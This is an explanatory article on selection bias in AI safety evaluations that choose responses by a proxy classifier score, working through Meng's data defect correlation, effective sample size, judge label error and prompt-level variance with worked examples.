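# Selection bias in evaluation sets chosen by a proxy classifier score

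## Target quantities, proxy scores and selected sets

Selection bias is the error that results when the items someone examines differ systematically from the items the conclusion covers. Pollsters and epidemiologists have dealt with it for most of a century. It arises in AI evaluation when evaluators use an easy-to-compute automatic score to choose which texts to examine carefully, then treat the result as if it described all the texts.

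Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 responses from a language model and wants to know what share of them are harmful. Trained reviewers must read each response against a written policy, and the budget covers only 2,000. The evaluator also has a safety classifier, a model that scores text for harmfulness or policy violation, and can run it on all 100,000 at little cost. The evaluator therefore sends the 2,000 highest-scoring responses to the reviewers. The share they mark as harmful may differ severalfold from the share among all 100,000, even when the score tracks harm only weakly, and the evaluator can't measure the error because nobody has reviewed the other 98,000.

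The *population* is everything the claim is about, here the 100,000 responses. The *target quantity* is what the evaluator wants to know about each item, here whether a careful human reviewer would call it harmful (1 for yes, 0 for no). The *proxy score* is an easily computed number available for every item, here the classifier's output between 0 and 1. The items sent to the reviewers form the *selected set*, and an item's *selection probability* is its chance of being included in that set under the selection procedure. Taking the top 2,000 gives those responses a selection probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0, while drawing 2,000 at random gives every response a probability of 0.02. A *probability sample* is one in which every item in the population had a known selection probability above zero. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for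 Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, treat such a sample as the foundation for any valid estimate of an AI system's performance.

The *mean* is the average. Since harmful responses count as 1 and harmless ones as 0, the population mean is the share of responses that are harmful. *Variance* measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. For a yes-or-no quantity with share p, it equals p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 when 1% of responses are harmful and 0.25 when half are. A set enriched with harmful responses therefore has a different variance as well as a different mean. When a model answers each prompt many times, selection can distort both the variance within prompts and the variance between them. *Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, where 0 means no linear relation.

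The correlation between a proxy score and human judgement can change with the kind of text. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared scores from the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, with their own ratings. The correlation was 0.83 on 100 web documents and 0.65 on 100 texts written by GPT-2, an early language model.

### Selection rules and what they leave out

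Evaluators use a handful of rules to get from scores to a selected set. In the running example they look like this:

| Rule | How it picks from the 100,000 | Responses with no chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Everything that scores 0.9 or more | Everything below 0.9 |
| Top k | The 2,000 highest scores | Everything from rank 2,001 down |
| Score bands | 500 at random from each of four bands | None, if the bands cover the whole scale |
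| Borderline only | Scores between 0.4 and 0.6 | Everything the classifier scored clearly high or clearly low |
| Earlier failures | Responses to prompts on which a previous model failed | Responses to prompts which that model handled well or never received |
| Weighted random draw | 2,000 at random, with higher scores more likely | None, if no weight is zero |

A cut-off deep in a pipeline can go unnoticed. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system that estimates how many records in a collection meet a stated criterion, and compares its cost with that of an exhaustive alternative. Even the exhaustive alternative sends a record to the judge (a language model that labels items in place of a human) only if a classifier has scored it at or above a threshold, which 20% of records reach. Of 1.37 million sampled records below the threshold, 99.58% carried a negative verdict. The remaining 0.42% is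 about 5,750 records, and for a rare criterion a remainder of that size can rival the number of matches above the threshold.

Top-k selection also leaves out every response below a cutoff score, but the cutoff depends on the other responses in the pool. A response that scores 0.8 may be selected from one pool and left out of another.

Sampling from every score band gives each item some chance of selection, but those chances can differ widely between bands. Gehman and colleagues drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal-width ranges of toxicity score, 100,000 in all, because toxic text is fairly rare online and a simple random sample would have contained little of it. Suppose that in the running example the top band holds 1,000 responses and the bottom band 90,000. With 500 drawn from each, a top-band response has a selection probability of 0.5 and a bottom-band response about 0.006. An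 evaluator can correct for that imbalance later if they keep the band sizes, but not if they keep only the pooled set.

Borderline selection is useful for improving the classifier, since labels near the decision boundary help to locate it. It's a poor way to learn about the population because it skips the responses the classifier is confident about, including harmful ones it mistakenly scores near zero.

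Some evaluation sets consist of prompts that made earlier models fail. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that had drawn highly toxic text from all five of the unmodified models they tested, which makes them a natural hard set for testing later models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Challenging Prompts collection as prompts from real use that previously induced misbehaviour. Testing on such a set will reveal a fault that only the new model has by chance, if at all.

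For weighted random draws the best-documented case comes from Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, set out the system that has run there daily for over a year, which estimates the share of views that go to violating content. Each item j gets a weight

w_j = C_j^ν (s_j^γ + ε),

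where C_j is the number of views the item had that day, s_j is a risk score from the platform's safety models, ν and γ control how much views and risk count (Pinterest sets both to 1), and ε is a small positive floor. The item's chance in a single draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The floor keeps that chance above zero however low the risk score. Items without a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median, so new content doesn't drop out either. Anything that somebody viewed that day can come up.

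Much selection follows no stated rule. Kawano and colleagues point out that in deployed systems, a conversation often reaches a human grader because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention, and nobody can specify the selection probability for a complaint. Published research has a similar problem. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found safety papers that cut existing datasets to as few as 40 or 50 prompts, sometimes to concentrate on harder examples. Many of these papers described their selection criteria poorly or not at all.

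### Why evaluators select by score

Evaluators select responses by a proxy score instead of at random mostly because harm is rare. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 2,000 will contain two harmful responses on average, and about one such sample in seven will contain none. An evaluator can't learn much from two examples about the kinds of harm that occur or whether a recent fix worked.

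Labels also cost money, and sometimes producing the thing to label costs more. Kawano and colleagues cite $9,337 in usage fees for running one model through HELM, a large benchmark suite. Where no answer key exists, human grading adds to the cost. Conversations with a deployed assistant already exist, so the expense is in reading them. Automated judges reduce the cost of labelling but don't eliminate it. Dobi and colleagues report that they cut labelling costs at Pinterest more than tenfold compared with human review, but a day's content can run to tens of millions of items and the company still samples.

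Some tests have also become too easy. In its system card for GPT-5 (the safety document published alongside a model), OpenAI wrote that recent models performed almost perfectly on its standard set of requests for disallowed content, so the set no longer usefully measured progress. The company said it would replace the set with a harder one, the Production Benchmarks. The GPT-5 card describes the conversations in the new set as "representative of production data". The later GPT-5.5 card calls them "representative of challenging examples from production data", which is a different population, and adds that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

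### Finding failures and estimating how common they are

A distorted set is still legitimate for some purposes. If the question is whether a model will ever give working instructions for some attack, one response that does so answers it, however the evaluator found the prompt. Developers can also use a distorted set as material for retraining, or to check that known faults have stayed fixed. For these purposes, a random sample would waste most of the budget on harmless text.

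Problems arise when someone uses the same set to estimate a frequency. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI observe that the usual pre-release tests serve two intertwined goals. One is to see how the model behaves under stress, in situations that hardly ever arise in real use. The other is to learn which misbehaviours it has and how often they will occur after release. For the second goal, they criticise the usual test prompts as "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs" and propose sampling real conversations uniformly and having the new model write the next reply.

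When a proxy score has distorted an evaluation set, finding no failures is harder to interpret than finding some. A failure above the cut-off proves that failures exist. Finding none there is reassuring about the prompts below the cut-off only to the extent that failures would have scored above it, which can't be checked using the selected set's labels alone. Model comparisons are limited in a similar way, since a model that does better than another on a set of hard prompts may still do worse on ordinary traffic.

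### Selection bias, label error and sampling noise

A percentage can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to selection. One is *sampling noise*, the chance variation that comes from using a small sample. Beyer and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The observed rate is 50%, but the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, even if the prompts resemble real use. Four times as many prompts would roughly halve the interval's width.

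Drawing more items by the same rule does not reduce selection bias. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* predicted the wrong winner of the US presidential election from more than two million postal replies, which came mainly from its readers and from people with cars and telephones. George Gallup predicted the correct winner from about 50,000 responses.

*Label error* means that the judge, or the human reviewer, is wrong about an item. To see it in isolation, suppose a judge labels all 100,000 responses, so that there is no selection and no sampling, and suppose 100 of them are harmful. If the judge catches every one of these but also flags 0.1% of the harmless responses, it reports about 200, double the truth. Dobi and colleagues derive this from a short formula,

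measured share = r·θ + f·(1 − θ),

where θ is the true share, r the fraction of harmful items the judge catches and f the fraction of harmless items it flags. When harm is rare, f dominates: a judge that missed ten of the 100 would still report about 190.

Real judges are much less accurate than that. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on more than five million model outputs, and the measured success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges in *Safer or Luckier?* and found that apologetic wording alone could skew a judge's preference between two sources by up to 98%.

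Better labels on the same items reduce label error but not selection bias. To reduce selection bias, the evaluator has to change which items can enter the set, or know the selection probabilities and use them to weight the items. The two errors can also compound. If risky content is harder to judge, an error rate measured on a convenient batch of examples will be wrong for the population. Pinterest therefore estimates its judge's error rates on items drawn from the same probability sample as the main measurement.

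### Proxies standing in for outcomes

Even a correct label on a random sample measures only what the label defines. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks to assess whether their scores measure safety, which is a separate matter from selection by score. The review's hand-coded counts, which it presents as indicative, show that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail proportions, and that only 38% explicitly grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or social standard. Benchmarks regularly used refusal rates and toxicity scores as proxies for real harm, although halving a toxicity score need not halve anyone's exposure to harm. The review calls this a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which the designers first reduce an idea such as safety to a set of prompts,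 and then reduce the model's answers to a number.

One of the review's remedies is to multiply the failure rate on a category of prompts by how often such prompts occur in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts and 95.1% of its hate and toxicity prompts. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, those categories made up 0.05% and 0.14% of queries. Multiplying gives roughly 1 and 7 failures per 100,000 queries, a much wider gap than the refusal rates suggest. This calculation assumes that the benchmark's prompts in each category resemble the ones people send. If the benchmark's designers picked harder prompts, the 2.2% failure rate on self-harm applies only to those prompts, and the estimate of exposure will have the same selection bias.

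## How a weakly correlated score biases an average

Suppose the reviewers can now read 5,000 of the 100,000 responses, and that 2,000 of the 100,000 (2%) are harmful. The evaluator sends them the 5,000 responses with the highest scores, and they find 250 harmful ones. The harmful share of the selected set is 5%, which is 2.5 times the true share. The bias is this large even though the classifier is poor at finding harmful responses. Its top 5,000 include only 250 of the 2,000 harmful responses, while a random draw of 5,000 would include about 100.

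*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the error that selection introduces into an average. The formula holds for any selection procedure, random or not.

### Deriving the identity

The responses in the population are numbered from 1 to N. Let Y_j be the target quantity for response j, equal to 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. Let R_j be 1 if response j is in the selected set and 0 if not. The selected set holds n responses, a fraction f = n/N of the population.

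The mean of the selected set is the sum of R_j·Y_j divided by the sum of R_j. Dividing both sums by N turns them into averages over the whole population:

selected mean = avg(R·Y) / avg(R).

In the example, avg(R·Y) is 250/100,000 = 0.0025 and avg(R) is 0.05, which gives the 5%. Subtracting the population mean, avg(Y), leaves the error:

error = [avg(R·Y) − avg(R)·avg(Y)] / avg(R).

The expression in square brackets is the *covariance* of R and Y, which is positive when selected items tend to have higher values of Y. Here it is 0.0025 − 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0015, and dividing by 0.05 gives 0.03, the three percentage points of error.

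A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations (a standard deviation is the square root of a variance). R is a yes-or-no quantity with share f, so its standard deviation is sqrt(f(1 − f)). Write ρ for the correlation between R and Y, and σ for the standard deviation of Y. Substituting these and dividing by f gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ × sqrt((N − n)/n) × σ.

Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. In the example, σ is sqrt(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14 and sqrt(95,000/5,000) is 4.36, so ρ is 0.03/(4.36 × 0.14) = 0.049.

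The standard deviation σ measures how much harmfulness varies between responses, which affects how hard the average is to estimate. If all responses were equally harmful, any selection would give the right average. The square root depends only on the fraction of the population that the evaluator labels. It equals 9.95 at 1%, 4.36 at 5%, 1 at 50% and 0 at 100%. The data defect correlation measures the selection bias, and its sign shows whether the estimate is too high or too low.

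The weak classifier's correlation of 0.049 is small, but it is more than 15 times the typical size of the chance correlation in a simple random sample, which is 1/sqrt(N − 1), or about 0.003 for 100,000 responses. The highest possible ρ here is 0.62, because only 2% of responses are harmful and the selected set holds 5% of all responses. A perfect classifier would reach that maximum by putting all 2,000 harmful responses in the top 5,000. The selected set would then be 40% harmful, so a better classifier makes this particular estimate worse.

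### More labels from the same rule

Under random sampling, the typical ρ shrinks as the population grows, just fast enough to cancel N out of the error. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, check this by selecting each item with a coin flip. The identity then gives an average squared error of (1 − f)σ²/n, the textbook result, which depends on the population size only through f.

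When responses are selected by a score cut-off, collecting more of them does not shrink ρ. Suppose the evaluator collects 1,000,000 responses from the same model and the same users, and labels the top 5%, now 50,000. The harmful share in the selected set is still 5% and ρ is still 0.049. The usual 95% interval, which ran from 4.4% to 5.6% with 5,000 labels, now runs from 4.8% to 5.2% and still excludes the true 2%. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A random sample of 50 from the original top 5,000 would have the same bias, but its interval would usually be wide enough to include the true 2%.

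Lowering the cut-off reduces the error, but slowly. If the next 5,000 responses down the ranking included 200 harmful ones, 4.5% of the combined 10,000 would be harmful. The error is certain to reach zero only when the evaluator has labelled every response.

### What the labels are worth

The identity also gives an effective sample size that counts bias. A simple random sample of m responses has an average squared error of about σ²/m. Setting that equal to the squared error of the selected set and solving for m gives

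m = σ²/error² = 0.0196/0.0009 ≈ 22,

or, in terms of the data defect correlation, m ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ². For estimating the harmful share, the 5,000 labels are worth about 22 random ones.

Survey statisticians more often use Leslie Kish's version of effective sample size, which counts only the extra noise from unequal weights. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) stress in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* that this version leaves out selection bias. The 5,000 labels in the example all have equal weight, so Kish's version would give an effective sample size of 5,000.

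A random sample of 22 responses would still be too small, because most such samples would contain no harmful response. But 200 random labels would be enough to estimate the share of harmful responses with a standard error of about one percentage point. That is a third of the bias in the selected set, and it requires one twenty-fifth as many labels.

For a yes-or-no target, selection rates are easier to picture than correlations. The classifier selected 12.5% of the harmful responses and 4.8% of the harmless ones, a ratio of 2.6. Much smaller ratios can still reduce the effective sample size substantially. *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020) tabulates effective sample sizes for a testing programme that reaches 0.3% of a population. If 1% of people are infected and an infected person is 1.25 times as likely to get a test, all the tests together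 are as informative as 1,624 random ones. At a ratio of 1.65, that number falls to 242. If 5% are infected, the same two ratios give 345 and 53. In AI evaluation, Kawano and colleagues sampled user-chosen chatbot responses at 0.54 times the rate of rejected ones, which produced a correlation of about 0.03 in magnitude.

### From the score's correlation to the bias

An evaluator rarely knows ρ in advance, but may know r, the correlation between the proxy score and the target quantity, from earlier validation. The relation between ρ and r is simplest when the score and the target are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and each is a straight-line function of the other plus noise).

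Measure both in standard deviations from their means. The target then equals r times the score plus noise that has nothing to do with the score. Selection looks only at the score, so the noise drops out, and

ρ = r × (correlation between the score and being selected).

The correlation in brackets depends only on where the cut-off falls. It equals φ(c)/sqrt(f(1 − f)), where c is the cut-off in standard deviations and φ(c) is the height of the bell curve there. For a top-5% cut, c is 1.645 and φ(c) is 0.103, so ρ is 0.473 × r. Putting this into Meng's identity gives a shift in the mean of 2.06 × r × σ. The same calculation for other cuts gives:

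| Share selected | ρ as a multiple of r | Shift of the mean as a multiple of r × σ | Worth of all the labels if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 157 |
| Top 20% | 0.70 | 1.40 | 51 |
| Top 5% | 0.47 | 2.06 | 24 |
| Top 1% | 0.27 | 2.67 | 14 |

As the cut tightens, the data defect correlation falls and the bias grows. A small ρ therefore doesn't mean the bias is small, and an evaluator has to read it together with the fraction selected. The table omits population size because it makes no difference except in tiny populations. If r is 0.1, the top 5% of a billion responses also estimates the average only about as accurately as 24 randomly chosen labels.

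These multipliers are planning figures for a yes-or-no target such as harm, which can't be normally distributed. In the running example, ρ = 0.049 would imply an r near 0.10, but only if the rate of harm rose linearly with the score, and that line would give negative rates for low scores. A bigger problem is that r summarises the whole population, while a cut-off selects only the top of the ranking. A classifier might be useless on ordinary text but recognise one blatant kind of abuse very reliably. Its overall correlation with harm would be low, but the top 1% of its ranking could be almost entirely harmful.

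### Averages of other quantities

The derivation doesn't require Y to be 0 or 1. Meng states the identity for any function G of the outcome, so it applies to the population average of any such function. If reviewers grade severity from 0 to 10, G could be the grade itself, its square, or an indicator equal to 1 for grades above 7 and 0 otherwise. Variance depends on the average of the squares, so selection can also distort the measured spread.

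Each choice of G has its own data defect correlation, so the same selected set can be nearly unbiased for one statistic and badly biased for another. For example, selecting with a classifier that reacts to swear words may greatly shift the measured share of rude responses but barely change the measured share with false medical claims.

The identity also applies to some error rates, if the population is chosen correctly. A judge's false-alarm rate, for example, is an average over the harmless responses, so those are the population. The identity doesn't extend to the most harmful response a model will ever give, because that is a maximum. Meng describes defining a comparable measure for a population's maximum or minimum as an open problem.

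### Two presidential elections

The data defect correlation ρ can't be computed from the selected set alone, since R is 1 for every item in it. Elections are useful because the official count later gives the population mean, so we can solve the identity for ρ.

Meng estimated this correlation for each state in the 2016 US presidential election by comparing the state's result with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 people, of whom 35,829 were matched to public voting records. For votes for Hillary Clinton, the state correlations scattered around zero. For votes for Donald Trump, they were almost all negative and centred near −0.005. Meng then imagined pooling all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign, which he guessed might cover 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. With a correlation of −0.005, that pool would be about as accurate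 as 400 random responses.

A small difference in response rates can produce this bias. If 1% of voters respond overall, a correlation of −0.005 between supporting Trump and responding means that about 0.95% of his supporters respond and 1.05% of everyone else. In a tied race, his share of the pool would then be 47.5%. The pool's apparent margin of error would be 0.06 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a random sample of 400.

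The 2.3 million responses are hypothetical, and the figure of 400 depends on every poll sharing the survey's raw, unweighted bias. But the state results also support the theory without relying on the pooling. If ρ is the same everywhere, the error relative to that of a random sample should grow with the square root of the number of voters, an exponent of 0.5. Meng estimated an exponent of 0.44 for Trump (standard error 0.09) and 0.15 for Clinton (standard error 0.16). The Clinton estimate is consistent with no growth.

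Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis on the same survey's 2024 edition, which had 60,000 respondents. The average correlation for Trump votes was −0.0044 among all respondents and −0.0030 after adjusting for turnout, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. The pollsters had matched respondents to randomly drawn American adults on visible traits such as gender and race, but this hadn't removed the bias. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were equivalent to a random sample of 19, and the 88 in Wyoming to a random sample of 17. Across all the states, this effective sample size ranged only from 12 to 22, which fits the formula, in which it depends on the fraction of the population sampled rather than the number of respondents.

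Chooi also tried to correct the 2024 estimates by plugging the 2016 correlation into the identity, which reduced the typical state-level error for Trump from 13 percentage points to 5. An evaluator could similarly label one population thoroughly, compute ρ and reuse it for other populations. Chooi warns that the correction probably worked because the two elections had similar correlations. Evaluators have less reason to expect this similarity, because a proxy score may track human judgement less closely on a new model's text, as the Perspective API's did on GPT-2's output.

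### Reinhart and Tibshirani's objections

The sharpest criticism of the framework came from a dispute about COVID-19 surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) applied Meng's identity to a survey that collected about 250,000 US responses a week through Facebook, and concluded that a week's data was no more informative than a random sample of 20. Reinhart and Tibshirani replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They belong to the group that runs the survey, so they had a stake in the answer, but readers can check their arguments independently.

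One argument is that the measure applies only to estimating a population's level. The survey's designers wanted to spot trends and compare places. Reinhart and Tibshirani simulated random samples to find how many people one would need to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did. It would have needed nearly 4,000 people on 27 March 2021, close to the survey's worst performance, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found the same pattern in India. A median week there had about 25,000 responses, which were as accurate as 2 random responses for estimating the vaccination rate and 1,922 for estimating its change since the week before. The bias was large but changed slowly, so most of it cancelled when one week's estimate was subtracted from the next.

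This objection has little force for much of AI evaluation, because the claims are about levels. The identity covers estimates such as "fewer than one response in 1,000 is harmful." The objection matters more for comparisons, though the identity still applies. When two models answer the same prompts, the difference between their failure rates is an average of prompt-by-prompt differences, with its own data defect correlation. The bias cancels if selection is unrelated to those differences.

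That is plausible when an evaluator tracks one model from week to week with a frozen classifier, a fixed cut-off and stable traffic, but not when the prompts were chosen because an older model failed on them. Suppose the old and new models each fail on 10% of all prompts. On the chosen prompts, the old model's recorded failure rate is 100% by construction. If the new model fails on 40% of them, it appears much better than the old one, even though their overall failure rates are the same.

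Reinhart and Tibshirani also show that the data defect correlation, ρ, can change when the selection mechanism doesn't. In their model of a vaccination campaign, two groups have fixed but different chances of answering the survey, and ρ rises because more people get vaccinated. The same can happen with a classifier. Suppose a safer model gives harmful responses only 0.2% of the time, and the classifier still selects 12.5% of harmful responses and 4.8% of harmless ones. Then ρ falls from 0.049 to 0.016, and the effective sample size rises from 22 to about 200. But harmful responses make up 0.51% of the selected set, still more than two and a half times their true share. For rare harms, people usually care about the ratio of the estimated share to the true one, so both ρ and the effective sample size make the problem look smaller than it is. An evaluator also can't compare ρ between models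 to decide which evaluation had the better sampling.

Their most serious objection concerns measurement error. The identity assumes correct labels, as Meng himself says. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a survey that only vaccinated people answer, with a question so confusing that half of them get it backwards. If half the population is vaccinated, the survey estimate is 50%, which is correct. Solving the identity for ρ then gives zero, even though selection depends entirely on vaccination status. The same thing can happen in the running example if the judge is inaccurate. If it recognises 100 of the 250 harmful responses in the selected set and raises no false alarms, the measured rate is 2%, the true population share.

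Bradley and colleagues accept that ρ is no longer a correlation once labels contain errors, but maintain that the effective sample size remains valid because it is based on total error. Reinhart and Tibshirani reject the link between the effective sample size and the design effect, the standard measure for comparing a sampling plan with simple random sampling, because they define the design effect by variance alone. Meng defines it by total squared error. The calculation still holds under Meng's definition, but the effective sample size then reflects the size of the total error and can no longer be used to tell whether that error came from sampling or labelling.

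AI evaluators can't wave this objection away, since language models now do much of the labelling. Using several judges doesn't settle it either: as *PRISM* (2026), a proposal for correcting judges' scores, points out, judges can agree with one another on subjective tasks and still diverge from humans. But there is a way round it that a survey of people seldom allows. Let G be the judge's verdict instead of the truth. The total error then splits exactly in two:

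total error = (judged share in the selected set − judged share in the population) + (judged share in the population − true share in the population).

Meng's identity applies fully to the selection error in the left-hand bracket, because the judge's verdicts are correct records of its own output. The right-hand bracket is label error. An evaluator can measure the selection error by running the judge on a random sample of the whole population, and the label error by having people check some of those verdicts. In the example above, the judge would label 2% of the selected set as harmful. If it also recognised 40% of harmful responses elsewhere, it would label 0.8% of the population as harmful. The selection error is then +1.2 percentage points and the label error is −1.2, so they cancel.

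## How selection changes measured variance and correlation

Evaluators use the variance of their labels to set margins of error and to decide how many more labels to collect. They use the correlation between score and label to judge whether the classifier works well. Selecting by the score changes both, by amounts that evaluators can't work out from the bias in the average.

### Scores and targets that follow bell curves

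In the jointly normal case, the target is r times the score plus independent noise. Both the target and the score have variance 1 in these units, so the noise has variance 1 − r².

Keeping only the top of the ranking leaves a narrow slice of scores. The variance of the scores falls by a fraction

k = i(i − c),

where c is the cut-off and i is the average score of the selected items. For the top 5%, c is 1.645 and i is 2.063, so k is 0.86 and the selected scores keep only 14% of the original variance. The noise keeps all of its variance, so after selection the target's variance is r²(1 − k) + (1 − r²), or

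variance after selection = original variance × (1 − k × r²).

With a correlation of 0.3, the mean moves by 0.3 × 2.063 = 0.62 standard deviations, and the variance falls by 0.86 × 0.09, or about 8%.

The formula goes back to Karl Pearson's 1903 paper on how natural selection affects the variability and correlation of organs. Animal breeders still use it. They choose parents by estimated genetic merit but care about true merit, just as an evaluator selects items by classifier score but cares about actual harm. Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma (2012), in *Response to genomic selection*, give the same k of 0.86 for the top 5% and put its usual range in breeding at 0.7 to 0.9.

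Selection shifts the target's mean in proportion to r but reduces its variance in proportion to r², because variance is in squared units. Raising the score by one standard deviation raises the expected target by r standard deviations, so differences in score account for only r² of the target's variance. If r is 0.3, that's 9%, and selecting on the score doesn't reduce the other 91%. A correlation of −0.3 would lower the mean by 0.62 standard deviations and still cut the variance by 8%.

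| Share selected | k | Fall in variance if r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 | If r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.64 | 0.6% | 6% | 41% |
| Top 20% | 0.78 | 0.8% | 7% | 50% |
| Top 5% | 0.86 | 0.9% | 8% | 55% |
| Top 1% | 0.90 | 0.9% | 8% | 58% |

Since k never exceeds 1, selection can't reduce the variance by more than a fraction r², but the mean keeps shifting as the cut gets stricter. So a spread close to the population's is no evidence that a set is representative. When r is 0.3, the standard deviation in the top 5% is still 96% of the population's, even though the mean is badly off.

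Other selection rules can increase the variance. Suppose an evaluator pools the top 5% of scores with the bottom 5% to get a clear contrast. The two shifts in the mean cancel, so the average is still correct, but the variance of the selected scores is 4.4 times that of the full set. If r is 0.3, the target's variance rises by about 30%.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

The variance of a yes-or-no target depends only on its mean p and equals p(1 − p). In the running example, the harmful share rises from 2% to 5%, so the variance rises from 0.0196 to 0.0475, a factor of about 2.4. The formula for normally distributed variables, with r near 0.10, would have predicted a 1% decrease.

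The normal formula fails here because it assumes the noise has the same variance at every score. With yes-or-no labels, the noise grows as the rate of harm rises from zero towards one half. A better classifier makes the increase larger. The perfect one, whose top 5,000 were 40% harmful, would give a label variance of 0.24, about 12 times the population's. Severity grades behave similarly when nearly all responses get a zero.

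The effect on a study plan depends on how the evaluator states the precision they want. Suppose they use the 5% figure from a pilot to plan a random sample. If they want a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point, they will plan for 7,600 labels when about 3,100 would be enough. If they want a standard error of a tenth of the harmful share p, the required number of labels is (1 − p)/p × 100, so they will plan for 1,900 when they need 4,900. People usually want the second kind of precision for rare harms, so a study planned from an enriched pilot will tend to be too small.

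### Variation within prompts and between prompts

So far each item has been a single response with a fixed label. Many evaluations instead select prompts and let the model answer each one several times, and the answers differ because the model generates text partly at random. Let p_i be the probability that the model gives a harmful response to prompt i. If someone draws a prompt at random and then a response to it, the *law of total variance* splits the variance of the outcome in two:

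total variance = Var(p_i) + average of p_i(1 − p_i).

The left-hand term is the between-prompt variance, which is how much the failure rate varies between prompts. The right-hand term is the within-prompt variance, which is how much the outcome varies between repeated answers to the same prompt. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, points out that p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2, where an answer is equally likely to pass or fail. Prompts that always fail or never fail add nothing to the within-prompt variance.

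Suppose a model never gives a harmful response to 90% of prompts, does so half the time for 8%, and always does for the remaining 2%. The overall rate of harm is 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 6%, so the total variance is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. Outcomes vary between responses to the same prompt only in the 8% group, so the within-prompt variance is 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02, or 35% of the total.

A high-score rule, which selects prompts that the classifier scores highly, might take 10% of the never-harmful prompts, 30% of the half-the-time prompts and 90% of the always-harmful ones. A borderline rule, which selects prompts where the classifier is unsure, might take 5%, 80% and 10% of these groups. An evaluator might instead run every prompt once and keep those that produced a harmful response, which takes none of the never-harmful prompts, half of the half-the-time prompts and all of the always-harmful ones.

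| Prompts | Rate of harm | Within-prompt variance | Between-prompt variance | Within-prompt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 6% | 0.020 | 0.036 | 35% |
| High-score rule | 23% | 0.045 | 0.130 | 26% |
| Borderline rule | 31% | 0.144 | 0.068 | 68% |
| One recorded failure | 67% | 0.167 | 0.056 | 75% |

The same model looks fairly consistent under the high-score rule and erratic under the borderline rule. This difference comes from the selection of prompts, since p_i for each prompt is unchanged. In the population, a third of all harmful responses come from prompts that fail every time, but an evaluator who saw only the borderline set might conclude that harm is mostly due to chance in generation and that a second attempt would usually fix it.

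A set of prompts, each with one recorded failure, can show an improvement even when the developer changes nothing. On a second run, the failure rate falls from 100% to 67% because half of the new responses to prompts that fail half the time are harmless.

### How many responses to collect per prompt

The split matters for planning because repeated answers reduce only one part of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is the source of much of this analysis in AI evaluation, although the statistics are older. With n prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the average score is

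(between + within/K) / n.

Adding prompts reduces both parts of the variance, while adding responses per prompt reduces only the within-prompt part. Miller therefore advises raising K, the number of responses per prompt, only until the within-prompt variance divided by K is small compared with the between-prompt variance. In his illustration, p_i is spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the within-prompt variance 1/6 and the between-prompt variance 1/12. Going from one response to two cuts the total variance by a third, going from one to four cuts it by half, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

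Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, to remove the within-prompt variance, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the new setting. In the same illustration, with a one-word answer and a temperature of zero, the model always gives whichever answer was more likely before. The within-prompt variance disappears, but the between-prompt variance, which repeating prompts can't reduce, triples to 1/4.

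Costs give a definite answer for K. Suppose a new prompt costs C_p, for writing and checking it, and each response costs C_r to generate and grade. A budget of B then pays for B/(C_p + K × C_r) prompts. Substituting this for n and choosing the K that minimises the variance gives

best K = sqrt( (within/between) × (C_p/C_r) ).

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to tests of code-writing models. If a prompt costs ten times as much as a response, the best K in the three-type population is about 2.3. Estimating the two parts from the high-score set would give 1.9, and estimating them from the borderline set would give 4.6.

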